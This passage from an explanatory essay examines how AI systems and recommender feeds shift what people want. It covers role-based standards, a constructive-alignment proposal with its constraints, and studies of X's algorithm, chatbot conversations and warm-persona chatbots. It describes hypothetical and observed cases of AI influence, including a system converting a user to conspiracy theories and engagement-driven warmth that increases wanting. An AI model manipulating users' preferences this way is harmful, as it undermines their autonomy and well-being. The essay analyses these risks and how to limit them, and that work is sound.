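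This helps distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana hired the trainer and can dismiss it, she has a good deal of control over how she changes, whereas Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. But some legitimate changes, such as becoming a parent, are hard to stop halfway. People can also choose each step of a process freely and still end up somewhere they would have refused to go, because each step changes which step they want to take next. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point, not a complete test.

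### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that we shouldn't try to match a machine to a person's preferences. They think it should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should help negotiate those standards. A machine with a narrow task would follow the norms of that task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

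We already judge people this way. We expect a travel agent to tell the hunter honestly what town is like, and we would object if the agent worked on his feelings until he stopped liking the bush. But we expect a teacher to change what pupils care about. The standards can allow different amounts of influence in cases with the same payoffs. None of the eight objectives can do this unless the designer adds an exception by hand.

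People will disagree about the standards for a good assistant, though. A developer might think it should keep users coming back, while a doctor might think it should send them to a clinic. The standards could also shift as people get used to AI assistants. Still, people often agree that someone has been a good friend or a bad doctor without having a theory of whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason for cautious optimism.

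### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat influence on preferences as unavoidable and try to govern it. They start from the claims that preferences change over time and have layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and that people construct them partly through interaction with the world, including machines. In their proposal, a machine estimates the person's well-being and tries to increase it, within limits on how it may change the person.

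| Constraint | What the machine must do |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid setting people's short-term wants against their long-term commitments |
| Reflective endorsement | Act in ways the person will still approve of at the end |
| Bounded influence | Keep the person's preferences close to what they would have been under some baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making people's factual beliefs less accurate |
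| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep people's options open when it is unclear what they want |

Some of these constraints make up for weaknesses in others. Once the system has converted Bob to conspiracy theories, he approves of the conversion, so reflective endorsement alone would allow it. Epistemic integrity would forbid it if the theories are false, and bounded influence might forbid it even if they are true.

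Bounded influence needs more work. Suppose we measure the hunter's preference by how much more he values the bush than town. It goes from 5 to −7, a shift of 12, or 2.4 a year if he changes steadily over five years. Kanwal and Tran want to cap the speed of such changes, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline at any time. The hunter would exceed a cap of 3 in the second year, when he reaches 4.8 from the baseline, although he never changes by more than 2.4 in a year. They also add up these distances over time and limit the total. A lasting change therefore uses up more of the limit every year, even if the machine has stopped influencing him.

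Rewriting the formula would be easy enough, but choosing the baseline would be harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for educational software. They accept that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when someone's preferences result from addiction or discrimination. They also leave open how to measure coherence and how much influence to allow. Their proposal requires designers to state these judgements but doesn't specify which ones to make.

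### Do feeds and chatbots change what people want?

In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to spend seven weeks with either a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed or a feed picked by X's algorithm. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, such as crime and inflation, according to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing*. They also became 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

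Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* reports that people had started following conservative activists while using the algorithm, and many kept following them afterwards, so their feeds stayed different. Much of what lasted was a change in their environment, so the result doesn't show that their preferences had become fixed. The experiment also found no effect on which party people identified with.

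An earlier study with Meta, described in We Demain's *Algorithme de X*, found no measurable change in political attitudes when Facebook users switched from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one in 2020. This is consistent with the later result from X, where switching the algorithm off also had little effect.

Chatbots can briefly shift what people care about without trying to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes discussing the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or argue for any values. The other participants read a fixed text of considerations that the same models had generated.

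On a questionnaire straight afterwards, people who had chatted gave more weight than the readers did to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to their obligations to others. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, and had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. Chatting seems to have changed what people had on their minds rather than their lasting values. That could still matter if the hunter accepts his cousin's offer straight after such a conversation.

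Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Asked afterwards about a future experience, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The effect was similar whichever partner people had originally wanted.

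In a second study, carried out with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The table gives the percentage who, before and after the study, would choose each partner to discuss personal issues. People could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6 → 43.2 | 82.6 → 72.3 |
| Anything | 24.9 → 34.4 | 80.5 → 75.1 |
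| Non-personal | 20.2 → 19.0 | 83.1 → 81.6 |

The groups differed at the start, but after the researchers allowed for this, the rise was still significantly larger in the first two rows than in the third. The fall in choosing a human was significantly larger only for people who had discussed personal topics. These are survey answers, so we don't know whether people actually confided less in their friends.

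We also can't conclude that people's fundamental preferences changed. In the five-minute study, people came away thinking AI gave better emotional support than they had expected. They may have wanted support all along and learned of another way to get it, as the hunter did when the shop opened.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a chatbot can make people want more of something they enjoy less. The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal, or colder and more formal. About 2,000 British adults then each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

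On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same month, people felt increasingly sad about the conversations ending, and more so with the warm versions. Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and here wanting seems to have grown while the gap in liking between the warm and cold versions shrank. However, much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been a response to that loss. The month of conversations had no detectable benefit for people's psychological or social health.

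Kirk and colleagues point out that developers who train chatbots on ratings of short conversations will overestimate how much people like a warm manner in the long run. The myopic objective overvalues clickbait in the same way.

### What a careful helper can do

Suppose the hunter asks a machine assistant whether he should take the flat. The assistant can start with help that both of his selves would welcome, such as checking the lease or correcting a false rumour about the water. This is unlikely to wrong either self, but it doesn't settle whether he should take the flat.

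The assistant could also ask his permission before trying to change his mind, and let him stop the process at any time. But his present self could then block a change he might later be grateful for. Instructions given in advance cause a similar problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore this and help her order fast food. The assistant has to overrule one of these instructions to follow the other.

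It could recommend a reversible trial, such as three months in a rented room while he keeps his hut. But if he needs five years to come to like town, he will mostly experience the unpleasant part in three months. Going home also may not undo every change, just as people who switched off X's algorithm kept following the accounts they had found through it.

The assistant's developers can avoid rewarding it for how satisfied users are months later, which removes one incentive for it to change their preferences. But the assistant would lose some useful abilities, such as teaching well, which requires planning ahead. Developers would also have to watch for responses that, like clickbait, appeal to users in the moment but don't serve them well. They can also track users over several months and compare them with a group that doesn't get the assistant. This is slow, withholds help from some people,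 and requires collecting a lot of private information.

The assistant could encourage the hunter to talk to his friends as well if he starts confiding in it every evening. Shi and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. Encouraging him is also an attempt to influence what he wants, and it won't help much if his friends have all moved to town.

Few developers would accept all these requirements for every product. Kanwal and Tran propose that the requirements increase with a system's influence. An app that gives the hunter bus times needs hardly any of these safeguards, while a companion he talks to every night for years needs most of them.
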